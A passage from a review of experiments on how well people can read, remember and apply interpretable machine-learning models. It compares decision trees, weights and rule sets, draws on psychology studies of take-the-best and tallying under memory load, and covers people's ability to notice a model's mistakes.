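Students had more ways to change the AI's answer in the counterfactual cases. With weights, some calculated the change they needed. One had a total of about 290 and a weight of 90 for height, and worked out that reducing the height by a little over 3 would bring the total below zero. Others picked an attribute with a large weight and adjusted it until the change felt big enough. With trees, students moved a value across the threshold for either the first or the last question on the path. With both kinds of explanation, some repeated a change from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one.

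### Accuracy in the main experiment

The researchers then recruited 340 people online and gave them a tree, a set of weights, or a random mixture of the two. Each person predicted the AI's answer in 40 cases, with feedback. They then tried to change the AI's answer in another 40 cases by altering one attribute, without feedback. The explanation was on the screen in some trials and hidden in others.

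This table shows the share of forward predictions that matched the AI:

| | Tree in view | Tree hidden | Weights in view | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | no significant change |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | no significant change | 72.3% |

For mushrooms, people did better with the tree than with the weights when they could see the explanation, and for wine, they did better with the weights when it was hidden. Bin Rawshan and colleagues discuss only differences with a p-value below 0.005, and they mention no difference between the two forms for wine with the explanation visible or for mushrooms with it hidden.

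People who guessed would be right in 50 per cent of cases, because the AI gave each answer half the time. People who followed the explanation perfectly would be right in 90 per cent, because the researchers chose cases in which each explanation agreed with the AI nine times out of ten. If we crudely assume that people either followed the explanation exactly or guessed, those who could see the mushroom explanation followed the tree in 72 per cent of cases and the weights in 39 per cent.

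Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the tree did so well on mushrooms. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree, with two fewer endpoints. The mushroom data were also more nonlinear, so a single weight per attribute describes them less well. For example, medium-sized mushrooms might be poisonous more often than small or large ones.

Nonlinearity could have misled people who judged by the sign and size of the weights, because the feedback would have seemed inconsistent. It can't have made an exact calculation less useful, since the weights agreed with the AI in 90 per cent of the chosen cases for both datasets. With only two datasets, the experiment can't separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of tree size.

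The researchers also varied the size of the explanations. Small trees had up to two questions on a path and large ones up to three, while small sets of weights had three weights and large ones six. Size had no significant effect on accuracy, but the range was narrow, and a reader of the large tree had at most one extra question to answer. In the alien experiments, longer rule sets mostly made people slower rather than less accurate. Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't report how long people took or how hard they found the task, so an effect on effort could have been missed.

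People were worse at changing the AI's answer than at predicting it. In the wine task, they succeeded in 43.6 per cent of cases with weights and 26.8 per cent with trees. In the mushroom task, the success rates did not differ significantly.

The wine result seems to favour weights for counterfactual questions, but the test counted a change as successful only if it altered the AI's answer, not just the tree's. The instructions asked people to change the attribute as little as possible, and a tree gives an exact threshold to cross. Someone could read the tree correctly, move the value just past the tree's threshold, and still fail because the AI's real threshold was a little further away. People with trees did make smaller changes.

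The researchers' simulation of readers, described below, supports this explanation. When simulated readers could see the wine tree and moved a value across one of its thresholds, they changed the tree's answer 61.3 per cent of the time but the AI's only 33.2 per cent. For those who used the sign and size of the weights, the figures were much closer, at 55.8 and 50.3 per cent. Much of the advantage for weights may therefore arise because the tree approximated the AI badly near the tree's thresholds. This problem does not arise when the model is itself the set of rules, as in the referral example.

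### Reading an explanation and recalling it

When the explanation was hidden in the experiment, accuracy with the tree fell by 14.8 percentage points on mushrooms and 10.9 on wine, but accuracy with the weights did not fall significantly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that trees are harder to recall than to read, whereas people can absorb weights more easily.

A person reading an explanation has to find the relevant parts and combine them, and a person working from memory has to recall those parts first. For example, a nurse can read a referral chart on the wall, but a paramedic without the chart has to remember it. An explanation that is easy to read may be hard to remember, so comparing the two kinds of rule while people can see them on a screen can't establish which is better for the paramedic.

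The students' comments show how they misremembered trees. One compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72, and another sometimes couldn't remember which attribute came next. Some students also forgot weights, but they could still use the direction of an attribute's effect. Knowing that a tree tests alcohol is much less useful without the threshold and the next test.

Scores with weights didn't fall significantly when the weights were hidden, but this doesn't prove that people remembered them. On mushrooms, people scored only 65.6 per cent with the weights in front of them, barely more than people with trees scored from memory. The weights may have helped them so little that hiding them made little difference. Wine is better evidence that people remembered the weights, because they scored 72.3 per cent from memory. But they also saw the AI's answer after each forward case,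 and could have learned from this that high alcohol usually meant Type 2 without remembering any weight.

An experiment can separate these possibilities only if it includes a group that gets feedback but never sees an explanation. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) included such a group in a second experiment, with 335 people and three datasets. Some of the other participants saw a signed bar for each attribute, which showed how much it had contributed to the AI's answer in that case. When the bars were hidden, people who had trained with them still predicted the AI's answers better than people who had never had an explanation, so they had learned something from the bars that the other group did not learn from feedback alone.

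The researchers fitted a model of each strategy to people's answers and estimated that, depending on the dataset, only 32 to 65 per cent were still adding up the contributions once the bars were hidden. The rest seemed to rely on a few attributes and compare each case with earlier ones. If people did the same in the experiment on trees and weights, their good accuracy from memory would partly reflect this simpler strategy instead of adding.

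The bars are also closer than the weights to an additive rule ensemble, because readers don't have to multiply. In earlier interviews for the same study, all the students who saw the bars ended up estimating the sum. They often looked only at the longest bars, and considered the short ones when the result was close. One just counted how many bars pointed each way. But the experiment had no group that used rules, so it can't show whether adding the bars is easier than following a decisive rule.

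An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found that people's estimates were much less accurate when the weights were hidden. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, had 160 people estimate an AI's predictions of house prices from four attributes. People who learned a single set of weights for all houses were wrong by about $145,000 on average with the weights in view and $270,000 with them hidden. With more detailed sets of weights, the average errors were $66,000 and $173,000.

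Part of this difference comes from the display. When the weights were in view, so was the price they produced, and people could base their answer on it without arithmetic. The task also differed from the one in the newer experiment, because estimating a price requires knowing the size of the total, whereas a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the total is above zero. Someone who remembers the direction and rough importance of each attribute can often answer yes or no correctly but would struggle to name a price. The 2026 experiments suggest that people remember weights well enough to give yes-or-no answers, but the 2024 result is a reason not to assume the same for numerical estimates.

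### A simulated reader

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a cognitive model to explain these patterns. The model is a program that imitates the steps a person might take. It has a memory, a process for turning evidence into an answer, and a way of choosing between strategies.

The memory stores small facts, such as the weight for alcohol. Each fact has an activation, and the simulated reader can recall it only if the activation is above a threshold. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the numbers of seconds since each earlier use of the fact, then:

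> activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − mismatches + noise

A mismatch is a difference between the fact and what the reader is looking for. Without mismatches or noise, a fact used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1) = −2.3. If the reader had also used it 4 seconds ago, its activation would be ln(0.1 + 0.5) = −0.5. Facts that people have used often and recently are therefore easier to recall.

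This puts trees at a disadvantage. The model stores six weights as six facts, but it needs 36 facts for a full tree with three questions on every path. Each of the tree's seven questions takes four facts (the attribute, the threshold and where each of the two branches leads), and each of its eight endpoints takes one, the answer. Following one path takes ten retrievals, three for each question and one for the answer. If each retrieval worked 95 per cent of the time, all ten would work only about 60 per cent of the time. The lower questions also get less practice, because readers use them only when a case reaches them, whereas they can use every weight on every case.

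Next, the simulated reader has to decide. For weights, the model measures how clearly the contributions favour one answer:

> evidence = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute sizes

Suppose the contributions are +3, −2.5 and +0.2. They sum to 0.7 and their absolute sizes sum to 5.7, so the evidence is 0.7/5.7, or about 0.12. If all three were positive, the evidence would be 5.7/5.7 = 1. The sign of the total determines which answer the evidence favours.

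The evidence then determines how often the reader gives the favoured answer:

> chance of the favoured answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × effort × evidence / noise²))

With effort and noise both set at 1, the chance is 56 per cent when the evidence is 0.12 and 88 per cent when it is 1. Doubling the effort raises these figures to 62 and 98 per cent. According to the model's formula for time, it also makes the first decision take about four times as long and the second about two and a half times as long. Extra effort therefore adds more time and improves the chance less when people face conflicting evidence.

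If the constant counts as a contribution, the evidence in the referral ensemble is 0.2/5.6 = 0.04 for the improving patient with a fever and a stiff neck, and 2.7/6.7 = 0.40 for a confused patient of 75 with low oxygen. The first patient is much harder to judge, and a count of rules misses this difference because the table of weights is the same length for both.

But the formula measures conflict, not the load of keeping a running total. It gives evidence of 1 for twenty positive contributions, just as it does for three. The model accounts for extra terms mainly by adding time to read and calculate. It stores facts such as weights and parts of trees, but no running total that the reader could forget halfway through, so it can't be used to test the main claim about sums and working memory.

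For trees, the model measures evidence by adding up how far each value is from its threshold along the path. This is questionable because a value far from its threshold can compensate for one that is almost on its threshold, while a real reader can still misjudge the close comparison, however clear the others are.

Finally, the simulated reader chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

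> value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost per second × seconds taken

For people who saw a mixture of trees and weights, the model mostly selected path-following, even on wine, where judging weights by sign and size was slightly more accurate. In the simulations with the wine explanations in view, path-following was 72.1 per cent accurate and judging by sign and size was 75.5 per cent accurate. The model estimated that path-following took 9.1 seconds and judging by sign and size took 11.1. Saving two seconds makes up for the 3.4 percentage points of lost accuracy if each second is worth more than about 1.7 points.

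None of this shows that people preferred trees or used them faster. Participants who saw the mixture couldn't choose between the two forms, because the computer picked one at random. The times of 9.1 and 11.1 seconds are estimates from the model, which counts one second for each reading step and two for each explicit calculation. Judging by sign and size involves no explicit calculation, so the two-second difference doesn't estimate how long arithmetic takes.

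The strategies attributed to participants in the main experiment are also inferences. The model mostly selected the sign and size strategy for wine and rough calculation for mushrooms, but participants worked online and nobody recorded their reasoning. In the simulations, rough calculation got only 48.1 per cent of wine cases right, slightly worse than guessing, while exact calculation would get 90 per cent right. The low score may reflect the model's assumptions more than people's arithmetic.

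The model's average accuracies were close to people's, with a correlation of 0.91 across twelve combinations of data, explanation and visibility. But the researchers had tuned it to each participant's answers on the same forward trials, so this is a weaker test than predicting the results of a new experiment. For the mushroom tree, a much simpler model, in which people follow the tree but sometimes make mistakes, did better on a measure that penalises extra adjustable settings. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using their model to form hypotheses and then testing them on people.

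### Other reasons for caution

The rules in the experiment were trees, and the large loss when the tree was hidden may not apply to an unordered set of sufficient rules, because memory may work differently for these. A reader who forgets the first question in a tree can't get started, whereas someone who remembers "oxygen below 90 per cent, so refer" can use that rule even after forgetting the other two. Forgetting a rule can still lead to a wrong "no". Bin Rawshan and colleagues say their model could handle decision sets if a researcher rewrote them in a common logical form, but they accept that this would ignore differences in how hard the forms are to read.

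The weights also applied to raw measurements, which added multiplication and awkward constants. Suppose a model scores wine by multiplying its alcohol percentage by 2 and subtracting 20. A 12 per cent wine gets +24 and −20, a total of +4, and the evidence formula gives 4/44 = 0.09. If the average wine has 10 per cent alcohol, the same model can be written as 2 points for each percentage point above average. The wine then gets +4 directly, and the formula gives 1. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, measure attributes from their averages because they think the constant can confuse lay users. An additive rule ensemble usually has a constant too, but needs no multiplication.

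Some of the difference in recall could come from the instructions. The printed tutorial for weights advised people to focus on attributes that usually made large contributions, and gave an example for wine. This showed people which parts were worth remembering and encouraged one of the strategies later inferred using the model. Only the tutorial for trees included a line telling people that they did not need to copy the tree down, because they would see it again.

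A further 300 people, 47 per cent of those who took part in the screening, were excluded because they failed a comprehension check. One question asked whether a positive total meant Type 2, and another whether the reader of a tree follows a single path. As in the alien experiments, the results therefore describe only people who understood the basics. If one form caused more failures than the other, the exclusions would have made that form look easier than it is, but the paper gives only the total number of exclusions, so readers cannot check this. The related experiments had the same problem, with 165 people excluded from the one with signed bars and 336 from the one on house prices.

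## Psychological experiments on single cues, added cues and memory load

None of the experiments described so far gave people a second task to occupy their working memory, but psychologists have often done so when studying how people choose between options and learn categories. In several of those experiments, the second task disrupted applying one decisive rule more than it disrupted adding up evidence, the opposite of what we would expect if adding took more working memory. However, most of the people in this research chose or learned their own way of deciding, whereas someone using a model is given one and has to follow it exactly.

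### Deciding by one cue

A cue is a fact that makes an answer more likely without proving it. For example, a German city with a football team in the top league is probably larger than one without. A strategy is compensatory if several weaker cues can together outweigh the best one, as they can in a weighted sum, and noncompensatory if no number of weaker cues can.

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a noncompensatory strategy called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person who has heard of only one picks that one. A person who has heard of both goes through the cues from the most reliable to the least, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and picks the city it favours.

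Suppose that only city A has a top football team, while only city B is a state capital, has a university and is on the intercity rail network. If the football team is the most reliable cue that separates the cities, a person using take-the-best picks A. A person using tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each city, picks B by three to one.

Tallying works like a checklist of one-point items. Take-the-best works like a decision list, because it uses a cue only if the cues above it don't settle the choice. Experiments on take-the-best are therefore only indirect evidence about sufficient rule sets, whose rules have no order.

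Gigerenzer and Goldstein predicted that take-the-best would mainly reduce how much people had to look up. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the 83 largest German cities and had them compare every pair. The simulated people looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 available cue values (ten for each city) when they used take-the-best, and all 20 when they used strategies that add up the evidence. Take-the-best and a weighted tally were both 65.8 per cent accurate.

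A count of look-ups leaves out the effort of remembering which cue comes next. The saving also depends on how often the top cues decide between two cities. The most reliable cue, whether a city is the national capital, separates only 2 per cent of pairs, and the next two separate 25 and 30 per cent. If these cues were independent, someone who knew all the facts would have to go past the third cue for about half of the pairs.

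People's choices don't always show whether they added up the cues. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so a weighted sum always gives the same answer as take-the-best. Bröder and Gaissmaier (2007), in *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, looked at response times instead, using five earlier experiments with 415 people and one new experiment. People had to recall the cues from memory. Those whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when the strategy required more cues, which suggests that they stopped at the first decisive one.

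### When people choose to use one cue

In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) reviewed their own experiments, many of which used a stock market game. Players chose between imaginary companies using a few yes-or-no cues, and the researchers inferred each player's probable strategy from these choices.

Players adapted their strategies to the game. In an experiment from 2000, about 65 per cent made choices that fitted take-the-best when information was expensive. Across 11 later conditions, more people used take-the-best where it paid better, with a correlation of 0.83. But players tended to start by using all the information they could get, and in a 2003 experiment, 38 per cent kept paying for a useless cue.

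In another experiment from 2003, Bröder and Schiffer added a memory load by having half of the players count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits while they chose between companies. Only 26 per cent of these players used take-the-best, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not have to count. If adding up the evidence takes more working memory than take-the-best, the counting should have had the opposite effect.

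Players earned slightly more with take-the-best in this game. Bröder and Newell therefore think that the counting kept players from discovering the better strategy, and that neither strategy was hard to carry out. Intelligence test results fit this explanation. In games where take-the-best paid better, the people who used it scored slightly higher on these tests than those who combined cues, although people with less mental capacity might be expected to favor a strategy that saves effort.

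This is good evidence that people can use several cues while their memory is busy, but weaker evidence that they can add accurately. A player who picks whichever company seems to have more in its favour will mostly make the same choices as someone who computes a weighted sum, and the researchers' method of identifying strategies allows for some mistakes. A reader of the referral ensemble has to add accurately, because scores of −0.2 and +0.2 require different answers. The reader also doesn't have to choose a strategy, the step that the counting seems to have disrupted.

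Memory load had the opposite effect when people had to recall the cues. In a 2006 experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, people memorised details about suspects in a fictional crime, then judged which of two was more likely to be guilty. Second tasks made take-the-best more common. Even without a second task, people seem more likely to rely on single cues when they have to recall them. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, cites a 2003 comparison in which 44 per cent of people used take-the-best when they had to remember the cues, compared with 20 per cent when the cues were on the screen.

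Bröder and Newell conclude that retrieving facts from memory takes effort but combining them usually does not, at least with up to three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no. If so, a decisive rule helps a doctor who has to recall a patient's findings, because the doctor can stop recalling them once a rule applies. It helps less if the doctor can read the findings in the patient's chart. The people in these experiments had to recall facts about a case, unlike the users of explanations who had to recall the rules or weights.

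Practice also matters. Players decided much faster after the first 10 to 20 rounds. When the researchers changed the payoffs after 80 rounds, many players kept their old strategy although it no longer suited the payoffs, especially if it combined cues, apparently because adding had become a habit. A nurse who works out the same score every day may find it far easier than a participant who sees it for the first time, and most of the experiments on interpretable models tested only first-time users.

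### Consumers who screen products

Some marketing research studies rules with the same form as a sufficient rule set. A shopper choosing among dozens of cameras might look closely only at those that are cheap and light, or that are waterproof. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Learning Optimized Or's of And's*, cite this research to support models made of a few ANDs joined by ORs. They write that marketing researchers strongly suspect that shoppers use such rules to reduce the cognitive load of considering every product.

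The main study they cite, *Disjunctions of Conjunctions, Cognitive Simplicity, and Consideration Sets* (Hauser, Toubia and colleagues, 2010), recorded which satellite navigation devices people would consider buying and fitted several kinds of model to their answers. Short rules that combined features with AND and OR predicted people's further answers better than ten other methods, some of which added up the value of each feature.

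The study supports the idea that sufficient rules resemble the way people narrow down a long list. But it inferred the rules from people's answers, and predicting those answers well doesn't prove that anyone had such a rule in mind. Shoppers also avoid a different load from the one at issue here. They save themselves the work of studying every product closely, and could do that with a rough points score too. Shoppers can bend their own rules without making a mistake, whereas a nurse who bends the referral rules has applied the model wrongly.

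### Combining cues at a glance

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, question whether people in a hurry rely on single cues because their mental capacity is limited. Many of the experiments that found this reliance used Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information in a box until the person opens it with the mouse. Someone with a few seconds to decide has no time to open every box, however quickly they could combine the contents.

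Glöckner and Betsch ran three experiments and found that when people could see all the information at once, they very quickly made choices that fitted a weighted sum. They think this shows how much of decision making is automatic. If they are right, people can combine several cues without deliberately keeping a running total, and so avoid the load that adding is assumed to impose in the argument for sufficient rules.

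*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) found that people under the most time pressure gave most weight to a single feature, and considered other features more when they had more time. Pachur reviewed earlier studies in which all the cues were in view and found that the share of people using a noncompensatory strategy, in which less important cues cannot outweigh a more important one, ranged from 0 to 81 per cent. The share tended to be higher in studies that had more cues or used different symbols for each cue instead of the same ticks and crosses for all of them.

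Pachur suggests that this has to do with how people judge quantities. People can see at a glance how many objects there are when there are about four or fewer, but have to count larger numbers, which is slower. To test this, Pachur had people pick the more valuable of two diamonds, described by either four or eight attributes. The screen also showed how important each attribute was. The first experiment had 80 participants, 20 for each combination of four or eight attributes and uniform or varied symbols. The second experiment had more participants.

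More people used a noncompensatory strategy with eight attributes than with four, while the type of symbol made no difference. Those who still combined all eight were rather slow and made many errors. This is fairly encouraging for the referral ensemble, which has only five rules, but less so for the RuleFit models described earlier, where more than five rules fired on the average case.

Combining cues at a glance is also different from calculating a total. The diamonds had yes-or-no attributes, and people only had to say which of two was better. A quick impression like that may not be enough for the referral ensemble, which uses signed decimals.

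### Following a given strategy under pressure

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. By that definition, the most relevant psychological experiments are those where researchers told people which strategy to use and checked whether they followed it.

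In *Quantifying Simplicity*, a 2015 conference paper, Fechner, Schooler and Pachur had 84 people judge which of two animals lives longer, using five attributes shown as symbols. Half had to use take-the-best and half tallying. Meanwhile, some people had to count bird calls separately for each of up to three species, and others had no calls to count.

People were faster with take-the-best than with tallying when they had few or no species to count and one of the first few attributes settled the question. They were slower with it when they had to count more species and check more attributes. They applied both strategies accurately, and counting species reduced their accuracy only slightly.

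Fechner and colleagues explain this with a computer simulation of the task. The simulated person can hold the current step of only one task in working memory. When a bird call takes that place, the person has to retrieve the unfinished decision from longer-term memory before continuing. When the load was heavy and there were many attributes to check, take-the-best required more retrieving, updating and switching between tasks than tallying. The journal version, *Cognitive costs of decision-making strategies* (2018), gives the same explanation.

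This contradicts the assumption that a decisive rule always puts less load on working memory. To use take-the-best, people have to keep track of their place in a ranking, whereas tallying lets them look at the attributes in any order and keep a small count. But the experiment didn't include weights such as +1.2 and −0.9, which are harder to add than the 1s in a tally. Readers of a sufficient rule set also don't need to remember a ranking, and they can keep their place on a printed page with a finger. The result is more worrying for decision lists that people have to apply from memory.

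Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that the display can determine which strategy is easier. People compared two imaginary countries on seven economic statistics and said which would have the higher gross domestic product the following year. After practising their assigned strategy with feedback, they made 72 comparisons at their own pace and 72 with a limit of two seconds each. The two strategies always gave opposite answers, so each response showed whether the person had followed instructions.

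| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the statistics | random each time | most important first |
| How each country's result appeared | coloured ticks and crosses | words such as "better" and "worse" |
| People told to use take-the-best | 99 | 97 |
| People told to use tallying | 107 | 97 |
| Faster and more accurate strategy | tallying | take-the-best |
| Effect of strategy on accuracy (η²) | 0.62 | 0.44 |
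| Extra effect of time pressure on the weaker strategy (η²) | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Eta squared (η²) measures the size of an effect from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large. These effects are very large by that standard, and they go in opposite directions. In the first experiment, the time limit made people much worse at take-the-best but hardly affected tallying. In the second, it hurt tallying more than take-the-best.

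The first display made take-the-best especially hard to use. During practice, people could see a list that ranked the statistics by importance, but the list disappeared before the test. People using take-the-best then had to remember the ranking and find each statistic in a new place every time. Those using tallying didn't need the ranking and could see which country had more ticks. In the second experiment, the order on the screen showed the ranking, and people using tallying had to read every word. Because Bobadilla-Suarez and Love changed the order and the symbols together, their results can't show how much each change mattered.

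A printed decision list also gives the order in which to check the findings, so in that respect its readers are more like the people in the second experiment. But the patient's findings may still be scattered around the chart, as the statistics were in the first experiment. How easy a model is to use can therefore depend on whether the chart lists findings in the same order as the model.

Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded people who scored below 90 per cent in the second half of practice or missed too many deadlines. In the first experiment, this removed 26 of the 99 people using take-the-best but only one of the 107 who were tallying. In the second, it removed eight people using take-the-best and 13 who were tallying. The conclusions were the same with everyone included. So many people had trouble with take-the-best on the first display, although it can be explained in two sentences.

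### Learning categories with a second task

Research on category learning gives another reason to doubt that a simple rule needs little working memory. Waldron and Ashby (2001), in *The effects of concurrent task interference on category learning*, had people sort pictures into two categories by trial and error. In the simple version, one feature, such as the background colour, determined the category. In the complex version, a picture belonged to the first category if at least two of three features indicated that category.

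Some people also had to keep in mind the values and printed sizes of two digits. This second task greatly slowed the learning of the simple categories but did not significantly delay the learning of the complex ones. Waldron and Ashby concluded that people have two learning systems. One tests rules that people can put into words, such as "blue background means category A", and relies on working memory. The other gradually learns to combine features without an explicit rule and relies much less on working memory.

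On this account, a rule is demanding because a person has to hold it in mind, check it against each new picture, and remember which other rules have already failed. What makes a decisive rule easy to state could then also make it harder to apply when distracted. If the same were true of people applying a model, the reverse of the usual claim about working memory would hold.

Nosofsky and Kruschke (2002) later disputed the conclusion about two systems. In *Single-system models and interference in category learning*, they showed that a model with only one learning system could produce the same results. In their model, people learn which features deserve attention, and the second task disrupts this. The disruption is more harmful when only one of the four features matters than when three do. Their model therefore still implies that a second task can interfere more with learning to use one feature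 than with learning to combine several.

Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, reanalysed a 2006 experiment by Zeithamova and Maddox that had also seemed to show two learning systems. When they kept only people who had learned the categories and done the second task adequately, the results were consistent with both kinds of learning sharing a single mental resource. Their three new experiments also pointed to a single resource. If that is right, memory load should hinder both kinds of learning, and any difference between them may be due more to how hard each task was than to separate systems.

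It is also hard to tell whether people in such experiments have learned to combine features. In the two-out-of-three task, someone who uses only one of the relevant features will be right 75 per cent of the time. Tharp and Pickering raised this problem in 2009 about a later experiment on similar categories, which counted eight correct answers in a row as success. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time will reach that standard after about 36 pictures on average. Some of the people who seemed to combine features under load may therefore have been using a single-feature rule.

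Other work suggests that a memory load can make people give up on rules. Hoffmann (2014) studied how load may lead people to judge new cases by their similarity to ones they remember, which is less demanding. In that research, "rule-based" judgment usually means weighing cues and adding them up, so a shift away from it under load would support the claim that deliberate adding takes working memory. Waldron and Ashby, however, used "rule" for a test of one feature. Both lines of research can therefore seem to show that rules are demanding, even though "rule" refers to opposite kinds of model in each.

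These people had to discover the categories, which is the biggest difference from reading a model. Waldron and Ashby considered their complex categories hard to put into words, and they probably are for someone learning from examples. But a designer could write the same categories as "at least two of these three features", or as three sufficient rules with two conditions each. Either version would spare the reader the search for a rule, the part of the task that a memory load seems to disrupt most.

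## Whether doing well in these studies shows that a model is understood

Most of the experiments described so far tested how quickly and accurately people could work out a model's output. A person can do that without understanding the model. For example, each of the eight rules for noughts and crosses names three squares. Someone who had never seen the game could check the rules and always get the answer right without noticing that the three squares in each rule form a line.

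People can also apply a model correctly without seeing where it fails. A nurse could use the three-rule referral set and never notice that it sends patients with a fever and a stiff neck to hospital even when they are already getting better. The nurse can work out the output without thinking about which patients the rules handle badly.

Slack and colleagues reply that their tasks give only a lower bound on understanding but are useful in themselves. If a client gets a high risk score, a defence lawyer may want to check the calculation and argue about how much small changes in the facts would alter the score. That is a fair point, but the lawyer may also want to argue that the model shouldn't count a certain fact at all, which neither task tests.

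We can't use a lower bound to rank two models that both pass it. In the 2019 experiment, people did better with the tree than with the regression, but they beat guessing with both. The result shows that the tree was easier to work through, but it doesn't show that people knew more about what it had learned. Some people who fail the task probably also understand the model. Someone who can't multiply −218 by 0.2 may still see which facts count most and object to one of them.

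Researchers can test for more than this. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe 2018 work by Muggleton and colleagues, who measured whether people could apply a concept to new cases and whether they could give it a meaningful name. For noughts and crosses, a good name would be "three in a row". The 2016 test in which students described a class in words comes close to the naming test, but a student with a decision set could get full marks by copying out the rules.

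### Ease and acceptance

People may reject a rule that they find easy to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, which nobody would believe. They call one model more plausible than another if users are more likely to accept it, and in their 2019 paper they test whether people find shorter rules more plausible.

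Fürnkranz and colleagues showed paid online workers pairs of rules that predicted the same outcome, and asked which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The rules in a pair mostly had about the same accuracy and number of cases covered. The researchers chose topics that people could follow but not judge reliably, so that the workers would have to rely on common sense.

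The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1). A positive value means people preferred longer rules.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | τ | τ after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
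| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for the other two subjects. These 1,002 judgements come from the first of five experiments, which together produced 2,958.

People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. A reader who takes a rule's conditions that way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes it cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore gave a second group extra screening questions, in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true together. To pass, participants had to prefer the other rule. In this group, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

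Misreading "and" may therefore explain the result for cities, but it doesn't seem to explain all of the result for mushrooms. The comparison is imperfect because the extra questions also left a more select group. With them, 31 per cent of people failed the screening for cities and 44 per cent for mushrooms, compared with 11 and 13 per cent without them. The mushroom result also depends on only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treated each judgement as independent evidence, although many concerned the same pair or came from the same person, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

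Defenders of load studies can reply that accepting a rule is a worse test of understanding than getting the right answer. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) acknowledge that people who find a rule plausible may have misunderstood it. Another of the five experiments illustrates this. When people could see how accurate each rule about films was and how many films it covered, they preferred the more accurate rules, but the number of films had no detectable effect. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 per cent). One more error would have made the second rule the less accurate of the two.

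People may ignore a model that they can use but don't believe, so a designer needs to know whether they can use it and whether they believe it. The experiment on rule length can't show whether people would more readily accept a model with decisive rules or one whose evidence adds up, because it compared individual rules, not whole models.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

People want interpretable models partly so that they can tell when a model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for some participants and eight features for others. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.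 All groups saw the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, people who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so by the standard of most load studies, this version was the most interpretable. But these people followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average by copying the model.

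The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

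Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that all the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Their other two experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

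Being good at forward simulation may have contributed to people's poor estimates. In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's output before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights predicted it more accurately, so they may have started from a figure that was far too high. Those who couldn't see the weights often assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they may have started from a lower figure. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the prediction step and the difference remained when there was no warning.

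The best argument for clear models comes from the same paper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. This would have been much harder to spot in a model they couldn't read. Someone who has time to study a model before anyone uses it may therefore benefit from clarity in a way that someone working through one case after another does not. The experiments also tested only one kind of model, in one domain, with lay people.

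None of the four experiments included rules, and sufficient rules could improve or weaken oversight. A reader of the referral set who stops at the first rule that applies has no reason to check whether the patient is improving, while the fifth row of the weighted table prompts that check. But a reader who is adding decimals may have less attention left for anything unusual about the patient that isn't in the table. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger.

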